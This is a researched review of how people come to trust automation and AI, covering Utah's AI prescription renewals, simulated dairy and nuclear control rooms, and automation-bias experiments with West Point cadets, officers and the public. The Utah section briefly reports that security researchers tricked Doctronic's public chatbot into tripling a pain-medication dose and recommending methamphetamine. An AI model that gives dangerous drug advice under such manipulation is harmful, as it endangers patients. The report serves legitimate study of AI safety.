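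The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients about signs of bleeding before renewing a blood thinner. Any worrying answer would send the request to a doctor. In its public terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals in the program, because the AI was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

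Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AMA and the American College of Physicians had also warned against AI prescriptions. Security researchers had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, though the Utah program has some separate safeguards.

More than half of the Chinese doctors said decisions about continuing a treatment would be a good place to start using AI prescribing, but Utah's board wanted to keep that task for licensed professionals. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because the Chinese doctors imagined reviewing each prescription themselves, while the board was considering a system that would eventually work without such a review. The board's members are also responsible for protecting patients, and 11 signatures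 do not show what most doctors in Utah think.

Utah's slides mention a "digital residency" as one possible way to regulate medical AI in the long run. Like a new doctor, an AI would train and then work under supervision. British air traffic controllers come to trust new colleagues in a similar way. To find out whether doctors come to trust an AI this way, Utah could ask the same doctors, before and after they see its record, whether they would let it renew prescriptions without their approval. The state has already invited the board to examine how often the AI and its reviewers agree.

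## Operators of industrial plants and nuclear control rooms

In the early 1990s, psychologists studied industrial automation much as Utah could study AI prescribing. They gave people a machine to work with and asked them repeatedly how much they trusted it as its record built up. Because the researchers decided when the machine would fail, they could compare each person's trust before and after a failure.

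The participants were not plant operators, although the papers often call them "operators" because of the part they played. The experiments show how people adjust to an unfamiliar machine over a few days, but not how twenty years in a control room would affect their judgement.

### Trust in a simulated dairy

Many of these experiments used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt and described the simulation in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump moves raw milk from a vat through a heater. If the milk comes out between 70 and 85 °C, a valve sends it to the output vat. Cooler milk goes back for reheating, while hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible by matching the flow of milk to the heat.

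The psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known experiment in 1992. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or leave it on automatic, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

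Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault. John Lee (1992) reports that the effects of a fault lasted for several trials in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the thesis that much of this work draws on. Jieun Lee adds that trust began to return even while a fault continued, though not to its former level. Perhaps people had learned what the faulty pump did and how to compensate for it.

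A steep drop in trust after one fault can be reasonable, because a broken pump usually stays broken until someone repairs it. If a pump first fails on the 26th trial, that failure is a better guide to the next trial than the pump's average of 25 successes in 26. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for air traffic management, describes later experiments in which Lewandowsky and colleagues also saw trust fall abruptly. They argued that this makes sense in an industrial plant, where someone may have to act at once.

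Lee and Moray could predict trust after a trial from trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a pump had failed. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that adding ratings from earlier trials did not improve the predictions. This is consistent with the finding that a fault's effects lasted for several trials. Each rating starts from the one before, so a fault can keep trust low without anyone thinking back to it.

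As an invented example, suppose a person's trust normally settles at 8, a fault lowers it by 3 points, and each good trial closes 30% of the remaining gap to 8. Trust drops to 5 after a fault, then climbs to 5.9, 6.5, 7.0 and 7.3 over the next four good trials.

Most opinion surveys measure trust at only one point on such a curve. An operator whose system failed yesterday may report much less trust than a colleague with the same years of service whose system last failed months ago. In a survey that records only years of service, this difference would look like noise.

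### Trust compared with self-confidence

In further experiments, Lee and Moray also asked participants how confident they were in their ability to run the plant by hand. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted the machine more than themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more.

The table follows an imaginary participant through several trials. All the ratings are invented.

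| What has just happened | Trust in the automatic pump | Confidence in manual control | Trust minus confidence | Likely choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training goes well | 7 | 5 | +2 | Automatic |
| The automatic pump fails | 4 | 5 | −1 | Manual |
| The pump works again for a while | 6 | 5 | +1 | Automatic |
| The participant practises by hand | 6 | 8 | −2 | Manual |
| The participant burns a batch of milk | 6 | 4 | +2 | Automatic |

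Trust stays at 6 in the last three rows, but the likely choice changes twice because the participant's self-confidence changes. A survey measuring only trust would not detect this effect of self-confidence.

The comparison between trust in automation and self-confidence may help explain why years of experience predict so little in surveys of pilots and doctors. If ten years in a job raise someone's trust in the automation from 5 to 7 and their self-confidence from 6 to 8, trust is still one point lower, so this person still prefers manual control.

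*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* concludes from Lee and Moray's work that a machine's faults, real or apparent, lower people's trust in it, while their own accidents lower their self-confidence. This pattern depends on people knowing whether they or the machine caused a problem. If a pump and a person are both adjusting the flow when the milk burns, the person may blame the wrong one.

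John Lee's statistical model, which combined trust and self-confidence with a lasting bias for each person, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Trust explained far less in the survey that asked pilots about smaller crews. But Lee was predicting what the same people would do from one trial to the next, which is easier than predicting how different people will judge a proposal none of them has tried.

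People's individual biases toward manual or automatic control matched their general attitudes to automation. Someone who strongly preferred manual control might switch to automatic only when their trust exceeded their self-confidence by 3 points, while someone enthusiastic about automation might switch when the two were equal. Experience with the plant changed people's choices, but their initial preferences still influenced them.

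Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what people did before severe accidents in a simulated plant. When a fault made automatic control impossible, people switched to manual. But when a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. They may not have realised that their own control was the problem, or may have thought they were about to fix it. This is evidence against assuming that people will hand over a task once they can no longer do it well.

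Yang and colleagues found a related effect in a simpler experiment. In their study, 75 adults viewed a series of pictures and then completed 40 trials in which they had to tell a picture they had seen from one they had not. In each trial, participants answered alone, received advice from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. Correct advice raised trust in the aid more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. Wrong advice lowered trust more than correct advice raised it, and there were signs that trust fell most when the participant's first answer had been right.

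If the same happens at work, skilled people will come to trust a machine less than beginners do, even when it performs equally well for both. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. A beginner who is right in 60 cases alone will see the aid correct 32 mistakes and contradict 12 right answers. An expert who is right in 95 cases alone will see it correct 4 mistakes and contradict 19 right answers. The expert's lower opinion of the aid would be reasonable, because the aid is less useful to an expert.

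### How distrust spreads

Muir and Moray used the same kind of dairy in experiments published in 1996. They found that when people said they trusted the pump, they mostly meant that it did its job properly.

Muir and Moray also tested whether distrust spreads. They gave some participants a pump that worked well but had an inaccurate display, and these participants came to trust the pump's controls less too. Distrust could spread to other functions of the same subsystem, but not to a similar, independent system. This suggests that people form opinions of particular machines rather than of automation in general, though they may distrust a whole machine because one part is faulty.

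In a real plant, operators can be right to blame the whole machine. Oil & Gas Journal's *Beyond back-to-basics* recounts a near-disaster in a tower that separates propane from other hydrocarbons. The automatic system controlled the pressure by adding steam. An anti-corrosion chemical had plugged both the relief valve and the connection through which the system measured pressure. The high-pressure alarm used the same connection, so it could not warn anyone. The narrator switched the steam to manual and temporarily relied on a gauge on the tower.

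In that case, one bad reading was a good reason to distrust both the controller and the alarm. Participants in the simulated dairy had no way to know whether the display and the controls shared a fault, so their suspicion was reasonable. Someone who knows how a plant's instruments are connected can tell which parts to distrust. Neither years of service nor a general trust rating measures this kind of task experience.

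Another of Muir and Moray's findings has not held up. They found that trust rested at first mainly on faith that the machine would cope with new situations, then on its dependability, and last on its predictability, the reverse of the order they had expected. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a database of replications, records this as a failed replication.

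The failure concerns what trust is based on. The Japanese research still found that trust rose as people used the machine, fell after faults and recovered during good performance, although the faults had a fairly small effect. The students also used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's participants did. Jieun Lee suggests this is because automation has become more familiar since the 1980s. That is plausible, but the two groups also came from different countries and used different versions of the program.

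### Students at the controls of a reactor

A nuclear control room is far more complicated than a simulated dairy. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Watkins, Grasso and colleagues write that a control room may have more than 8,000 displays and controls, including over 1,000 alarm tiles. Many plants are replacing old dials and switches with screens, and paper instructions with computer-based procedures that can carry out some steps automatically.

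Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, tested two ways of dividing decisions between the operator and the system. Under "management by consent", the system acts only after the operator approves. Under "management by exception", the system decides routine steps itself unless it meets particular circumstances, and the operator approves only critical decisions but may step in at any time.

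The participants were students with no experience of running a reactor. Each worked through an emergency procedure on a simulator under both arrangements. The analyses covered 30 to 44 students, depending on the measure. The table shows some of the results, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences. The first three measures are self-ratings, where a higher number means a greater burden.

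| Measure | Consent | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall workload | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Time pressure | 19.1 | 28.1* |
| Frustration | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| Accuracy on a second task | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Reaction time on a second task | 12.5 | 10.1* |

Students did not find the work easier when the system had more authority. They felt more rushed, probably because they had to keep up with the system's pace, whereas a system that waits for approval lets people pause. But they also reacted about a fifth faster on a simultaneous second task, so they may have had more attention to spare than they thought.

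Schreck and colleagues also compared the consent arrangement with an earlier experiment that used no automation. Average overall workload was 22.5 with the automated procedure, compared with 30.9 in the earlier experiment. This suggests that some automation helps, but part of the difference may have come from not having to talk to anyone. The earlier students had worked in crews of three, while the later ones worked alone, and the demand of listening to speech fell from 70 to 10 on a similar scale.

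The results on trust resemble John Lee's finding about individual biases. Students' general tendency to trust technology correlated with their trust in the procedure at 0.37 under consent and 0.43 under exception (14% and 18% of the variation). Expecting automation to perform very well had a weaker, non-significant relationship with trust.

In two experiments with the same kind of simulator, Watkins and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the two arrangements. People who expected automation to be perfect experienced a higher workload and performed less consistently. The first experiment closely matches the one by Schreck and colleagues, and the two teams share several members, so the reports should probably not count as independent confirmation.

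The students rated their trust in a system that someone else had set up, and nobody asked whether they would have chosen it. Their equal ratings therefore do not show that people are equally willing to work under either arrangement.

In another simulation, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared degrees of automation for controlling a steam generator (*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*). Two arrangements gave the best combined results, one in which the person and the machine act by consent and one with high automation. If both work about equally well, performance alone cannot settle who should have authority, so operators' preferences and legal responsibility matter more.

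### Whether students can stand in for operators

The NRC's researchers test students because they are easier to recruit than licensed operators and give more comparable results. Watkins and colleagues explain that real operators can reach a successful outcome in many different ways in a realistic scenario, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

The researchers also checked whether students could stand in for operators. In earlier experiments, students and former operators had similar workloads on simple tasks, such as checking a reading or operating a switch according to a rule, though some details differed. The researchers had cut the number of controls on the students' panels by 43% so that the task was about as complex for a student as the full panel was for an operator.

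Testing students on a simplified task is a sensible way to study workload but a poor way to study willingness to delegate. Simplifying the task removed much of the advantage that skill gives an operator. If people choose between manual and automatic control by comparing the machine with themselves, students lack half of what matters, the self-confidence that comes from years of running a plant. They also don't have to worry about losing a licence or about the safety of a real reactor.

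This could bias the results in either direction. Operators might be less willing than students to hand over control because they are more confident in their own ability, or more willing because they have seen colleagues make mistakes and know which automatic systems have worked for decades.

*Technology Affinity in the Nuclear Domain* used a questionnaire to compare students' and control-room operators' affinity for technology. It then examined whether, in a small crew of operators working through simulated scenarios, those with a greater affinity rated the system as easier to use. If they do, a regulator who relies on such ratings could approve a poor design because the people who tested it liked technology. Affinity for technology is a general attitude, though, and is not the same as willingness to delegate.

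In the 1980s, Shoshana Zuboff studied operators as their plants introduced computerised controls, and found more trust and acceptance among groups that had already been exposed to computer systems. One operator described judging a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy about being moved away from it. Such unease is partly a reasonable worry, because an operator who can no longer hear the boiler has one less way to notice that the computer is wrong.

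### The missing surveys of working operators

Unlike pilots and doctors, operators in refineries, chemical plants, power grids and nuclear stations do not seem to have been surveyed recently on both how much experience they have with automation and what they would let it decide. Hall and Joe's 2024 article covers how utilities and the nuclear industry have viewed control-room modernisation over ten years, but operators who want modern screens may not want software to run the plant.

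One reason for the gap is that few people do these jobs. Suppose a nuclear station has 40 licensed operators and all of them answer a survey. If half have long experience with automation, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two halves could be about 31 percentage points. For a more precise estimate, researchers would need to recruit several stations, each with its own equipment, procedures and management. Companies may also hesitate to let outsiders question staff about safety, and operators may hesitate to answer frankly if they think their employer could identify them.

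Researchers can get access to licensed crews, but they tend to study things other than the crews' opinions about automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear simulators, which examined whether people perform better when they can see what the automation is doing. In one experiment, an automated procedure took control of plant operations. The results are useful for designing such a system, but they do not show whether the crews thought it should have that much control.

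Research on trust in AI at nuclear plants is at an even earlier stage. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, considered chatbots that would only advise staff, by answering questions about the condition of equipment. The researchers found 41 relevant papers on trust in automation and AI, of which only five dealt with operators' skill. They note that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

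Yamani and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies of AI in general, which found that people trusted AI more if they understood it better or had more expertise in their task. They infer that operators with more experience of AI are more likely to trust it. This gives some support to the idea that familiarity makes people more willing to rely on AI, although it could also be that people who already trust AI are more likely to gain experience with it. The finding on expertise is in some tension with the simulated dairy study, where greater confidence in their own skill made people less likely to use the automation. Perhaps experts can recognise good advice and therefore trust it, but still prefer to act on it themselves.

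In the combined studies, age did not significantly predict trust, but Yamani and colleagues still want researchers to separate expertise from age. In some studies people relied on automation more when the stakes were high, and in others they relied on it less.

Yamani and colleagues are now comparing university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. The employees should know more about nuclear power than the students, but many of them have presumably never operated a commercial reactor. The comparison could show whether technical knowledge affects trust, but not how running a plant affects it.

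### Alarms, procedures and licences

Even a good opinion survey would probably predict reliance on automation less well in a control room than in a doctor's office, because operators have limited freedom to decide what to delegate. The number of alarms already forces them to hand some work to machines. One failure can set off many alarms, since each affected part of the plant may trigger its own. If 120 alarms sounded in ten minutes, an operator would have five seconds for each.

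No one can investigate a fault that quickly, so the operator must rely on software or the layout of the panel to show which alarms matter. An operator might strongly oppose letting a machine choose the response to a fault, yet still depend on it to direct their attention. Software that hides an important alarm can determine the outcome even if it has no authority to act, as can an AI summary that leaves out a patient's allergy.

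Some events also happen too fast for anyone to consider whether they trust the machine. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* cites research by Toshiyuki Inagaki, who argues that in such cases the automation must have the authority to act on its own. Nuclear plants already have automatic protections of this kind. In the NRC's classification, as Schreck and colleagues reproduce it, people may be able to start a fully autonomous system manually but normally cannot disable it, so an operator who distrusts the system can't refuse to delegate to it.

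In slower emergencies, crews follow written procedures, and the people who wrote them have already made many of the decisions. If a procedure requires a certain valve to be closed when the pressure falls below a set value, letting a computer close it hands over little judgement. Deciding which procedure fits the situation takes much more. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) describes systems that combine live plant data with automated logic and can help crews choose a procedure as well as display it.

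An operator could reasonably let automation carry out the steps of a procedure but not make the diagnosis. But people also misdiagnose problems. Watkins and colleagues cite research in which operators under a high workload were prone to misread a situation because they did not consider several explanations for a strange reading. Software might help them by suggesting other explanations, but if it chose and started a procedure itself, it could commit the crew to the wrong one.

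Handing over routine work also makes it harder to take back. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a person usually has to take over when something is already wrong with the process, so unusual actions are needed. At that moment the person therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. An operator who has mostly watched a computer follow procedures may have neither. Aviation staff expressed the same worry about controllers who would step in only once a year.

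Licensing limits operators' choices further. US rules require licensed staff in the control room whenever the reactor is operating, however good its automation is. The NRC also reviews control room designs to check that they keep staff alert without overloading them. A company that wanted software to run an emergency procedure would have to satisfy the regulator first, and a crew could not decide on its own to let the software do it.

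Licensed operators may have much less influence than doctors over how much a machine decides. A doctor can start following an AI adviser's recommendations the same day they come to trust it, but an operator who trusts an automated procedure may still have to approve every step until the company and the regulator agree to change the rules.

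## Military cadets and the public in a target-identification experiment

Unlike reactor operators, participants in an experiment can largely choose how far to rely on a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who had earlier helped survey Americans about driverless cars and autonomous weapons, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They then repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers.

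### Friend or enemy

Similar mistakes have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, partly because the Patriot missile system failed to tell friendly aircraft from threats. The crew of the warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner and shot the plane down.

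Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten real rounds, the last five harder than the first five. In each round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

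In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they said it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. An adviser described as well tested was therefore wrong as often as any other, about half the time. Participants could not learn this because the real rounds gave no feedback.

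The participants always gave the final answer, so the experiment measures reliance on advice rather than willingness to delegate.

Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Most could barely do the task, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to consider a second opinion. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer 18% of the time after getting the AI's advice, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. Similarly, people in the simulated dairy used automation less when they were more confident in themselves.

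### The curve that rises and falls

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI, such as following news about it or having studied it, made up 40% of the score. Programming experience and use of applications that the person recognised as AI made up another 40%, and two quiz questions made up the remaining 20%. The score therefore mostly reflects general familiarity with AI and is a poor measure of experience with automation on the job.

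The researchers expected switching to rise with AI background and then fall. In their theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot understand its limits. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

To test the theory, they fitted a curve to the rounds with AI advice. If x is a person's background score, their model adds 1.289x − 1.547x² to the logarithm of the odds of switching. The first term raises the odds, while the second lowers them, slightly at first and then more steeply as x increases. The odds peak where 1.289 = 2 × 1.547x, or x = 0.42. They are then about 1.31 times as high as at x = 0, enough to raise switching from 20% to 25%.

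The table gives estimates for other scores based on the published coefficients, starting from the preprint's figure of 20% for people with no AI background.

| AI background score | Position in the sample | Predicted switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Lowest possible score | 20% |
| 0.20 | Half of participants score lower | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three-quarters score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the curve | 25% |
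| About 0.9 | Highest score anyone had | 19% |
| 1 | Nobody | 16% |

For at least three-quarters of participants, more AI background went with more switching. According to the preprint's text, switching peaks near the average AI background score of 0.22, but this is based on simple averages that aren't adjusted for age, education, country and other differences. In the adjusted model, switching peaks at a score almost twice as high.

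The fall in switching depends on far fewer people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The preprint reports that switching drops to 16% at the highest level of background, but that figure is for a score of 1, which nobody had. At the highest score anyone had, the model predicts about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background.

A curve with a squared term also has to turn at some point, whether or not switching actually falls. The negative coefficient is good evidence that the rise slows, but switching might level off rather than fall. When Horowitz and Kahn published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, the abstract still described automation bias as "leveling off" among people with the most AI background, which the data support better than a fall.

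Even a real fall in switching would not necessarily mean less automation bias, because people also switch to follow correct advice. If experts switch less than people with average scores, they may be catching more of the algorithm's mistakes or ignoring more of its good advice.

An analysis in the appendix separates the two better by comparing changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one, among people who had done badly in practice. Corrections made up around 50% of these changes among people with little AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. Switching at random would give about 50%, so those who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to switch. They may also have been more attentive or better at the task by then, and there were again few of them.

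### West Point cadets and people of the same age

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They had invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

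The researchers thought the cadets might rely on the algorithm too much, because soldiers have to decide quickly, or rely on it less than the public, because West Point teaches cadets about AI. The table shows the main results. Its figures for following and rejecting advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
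| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first error rates, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, understate how easily the AI misled people because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled on either measure, but they made only 20 such errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

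Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets showed less automation bias than the public but just as much algorithm aversion. The claim about algorithm aversion is doubtful. If the AI was right in half of the trials, failing to switch in 44.4% of all trials means failing to switch in 89% of those with correct advice. Such a high rate suggests that the count includes people who didn't switch because their first answer was already right.

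The cadets were probably in this position more often, because they were better at the task. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice and the AI was right in half of the 516 cadet trials (258), the cadets would already have been right in 199 of these and wrong in 59. They did not switch in 229 of the 258. Subtracting the 199 in which they were already right leaves about 30 of the 59 in which they would have refused a needed correction, or half. The same calculation for the public gives 304 refusals out of 382, or 80%.

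This is a rough estimate, since the real rounds had a time limit and participants may have improved with practice. But the two groups could easily differ a lot in algorithm aversion even though their rates in the table are equal. If so, the cadets were better at both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often after advice from an adviser described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young people from the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. Relying on the description did not help them, because the researchers had made the advisers described as extensively tested no more accurate than the others, though testing is a sensible thing to consider in real life.

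The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses, but they were also more likely to call it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while among the public, clearly more people agreed than disagreed. Measuring only enthusiasm would have been a poor way to predict who would follow the algorithm's mistakes.

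### Why the cadets were harder to mislead

The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training, and the article notes that West Point had made humans and machines in warfare its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Training is a plausible explanation, but Kahn and colleagues tested each cadet only once, had no untrained cadets for comparison, and acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military.

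In a statistical model of the trials with wrong AI advice, cadets' estimated odds of following that advice were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.39 (95% confidence interval about 0.19 to 0.81).

AI background made no detectable difference in the same model (coefficient 0.069, odds ratio 1.07). This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, because individuals who knew more should then have made fewer errors too. However, the model was limited to a straight-line relationship, so it could miss the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts.

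The earlier curve does not explain the cadets' results either. Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets started further along it, towards accurate calibration. But the cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak of the adjusted curve, where people switched most. (The new score gives the quiz more weight; with the old weights, the cadets' average would be about 0.39, still near the peak.) Based on the 2022 results, the cadets should have switched slightly more than the public.

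Skill at the task is another possible reason. The cadets did much better in the practice round, and someone who can tell that an aircraft is friendly needs advice less. The model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five aircraft are too few to measure skill well. A person who guessed every time would have a 19% chance of getting at least four right. Some of the difference in skill would therefore remain after the adjustment and appear as an effect of being a cadet.

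Effort may have mattered too. The young people from the public did hardly better than chance during practice, so some may not have understood the task or tried hard. Anyone who clicks at random will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, which the researchers would count as automation bias. The cadets had more reason to concentrate, because their course director asked them to take part and the task resembled their future work.

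West Point also selects its students, and those who volunteered for the study may have been unusually interested in AI. The cadets all attended an American institution, while the 702 members of the public came from nine countries, an average of 78 from each. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would be fairer but less precise, because the public sample probably included few of them.

The two groups also did the experiment three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because the aircraft had not changed and most people were still beginners with AI. But AI tools spread quickly between those years, and many people must have seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. A public sample from 2025 might have been harder to mislead, even without training.

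The army could separate these explanations by testing new cadets, assigning some at random to a course on AI, and testing everyone again after it. If the trained group improved more, neither selection nor nationality could explain the difference. Testing working officers would show whether the same holds after years in the job.

### What officers trust AI to do

Officers know more than cadets about military decisions, and Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has asked officers what kind of AI they would trust. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI. Senior officers might be more sceptical, and they have more influence over how the military uses it.

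In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future generals and admirals (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The scenarios varied at random in nine ways, including what the AI did, how accurate it was, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers.

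The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 for some of these features.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
| --- | --- |
| People and the AI share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest accuracy | 0.70 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Most civilian casualties | 0.47 |

Officers trusted fully autonomous AI less than systems with shared control, and less still when it carried out strikes. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. These ratings are consistent with support for conditional autonomy, but they do not show whether officers wanted to approve each action or would be content with a veto.

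Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, while the highest level of civilian casualties lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The sizes of these effects depend on how extreme the researcher made each feature, so they don't show that officers care three times as much about casualties as about control. Even fully autonomous systems scored a little above the midpoint on average. Many officers seem to object to autonomy more because of what the system might do than as a matter of principle.

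Lushenko stresses the importance of international oversight, but the officers trusted AI about equally under US and international rules, and mainly wanted some regulation. Lushenko also presents the results as evidence about high-level decisions, such as whether to escalate a war, but the scenarios described AI in ground, air and space systems used for tasks such as strikes and intelligence. An officer might trust AI to find a tank but not want it to recommend an invasion.

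*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a second experiment at the same colleges. Officers read about AI that either helped fight battles or shaped overall strategy, with either people or machines in control. They trusted machine-controlled strategic AI least, 18.8% less than a group that read a description without these details. Trust in strategic AI under human control was 10.5% lower than in that group.

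The officers also rated whether they supported using the technology, and their support did not always match their trust. Of the four arrangements, they most supported machine control on the battlefield, and they supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept it because of the military's plans. They could also think that using an AI they don't fully trust is better than losing to an enemy who acts faster.

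Cadets trusted AI more than senior officers did. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the first experiment to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at ordinary American universities. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the cadets were also more willing than the officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Military experience may make people more cautious about AI, but the officers were also much older. Their caution could come from their generation or from greater responsibility for what goes wrong.

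Officers elsewhere also want people in charge, at least when AI would command soldiers. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. The officers considered whether advanced AI could run limited, precisely defined operations on its own, including giving soldiers orders. In their comments, many insisted that people should have the last word, especially on lethal force. Some would let AI command other machines but not people, and some thought it could give an order when there was practically no alternative.

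Most comments from those surveyed in autumn 2025 favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would only give the enemy an advantage. The earlier groups had been more divided over restricting it to routine tasks, though each year's course had different students. In Turunen and Keinonen's summary, the officers support demanding uses of AI with a human "on the loop". That term usually means a person supervises and can intervene, which gives the machine more authority than many of the comments would allow.

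### Public opinion on AI in targeting

Armies already use AI to help choose targets in combat. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Commanders could share the work and prepare some targets in advance, but it is hard for people to examine each recommendation carefully at that pace, even if they formally make every decision.

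In January 2026, a month before the war, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and that it fell as the AI did more on its own. In every country, people were least willing to accept a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

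The other two lethal uses were advisory. In one, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, and in the other it suggested ways to attack during combat. None of the six questions described a weapon that strikes unless a person vetoes it. The survey therefore shows that people distinguish advice from full autonomy in war, but it does not show how much human control would satisfy them or whether reports from Iran have since changed their minds.

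People who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive of military AI, and this expectation predicted support better than their views on the use of force did. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs military AI because the technology is dangerous.

The researchers also suggest that everyday experience of AI shapes opinion about its military uses, but they measured people's beliefs about AI's benefits and risks, not how much those people had used it. The 2020 American survey described earlier did measure AI use, and people with higher familiarity scores were no more supportive of autonomous weapons.
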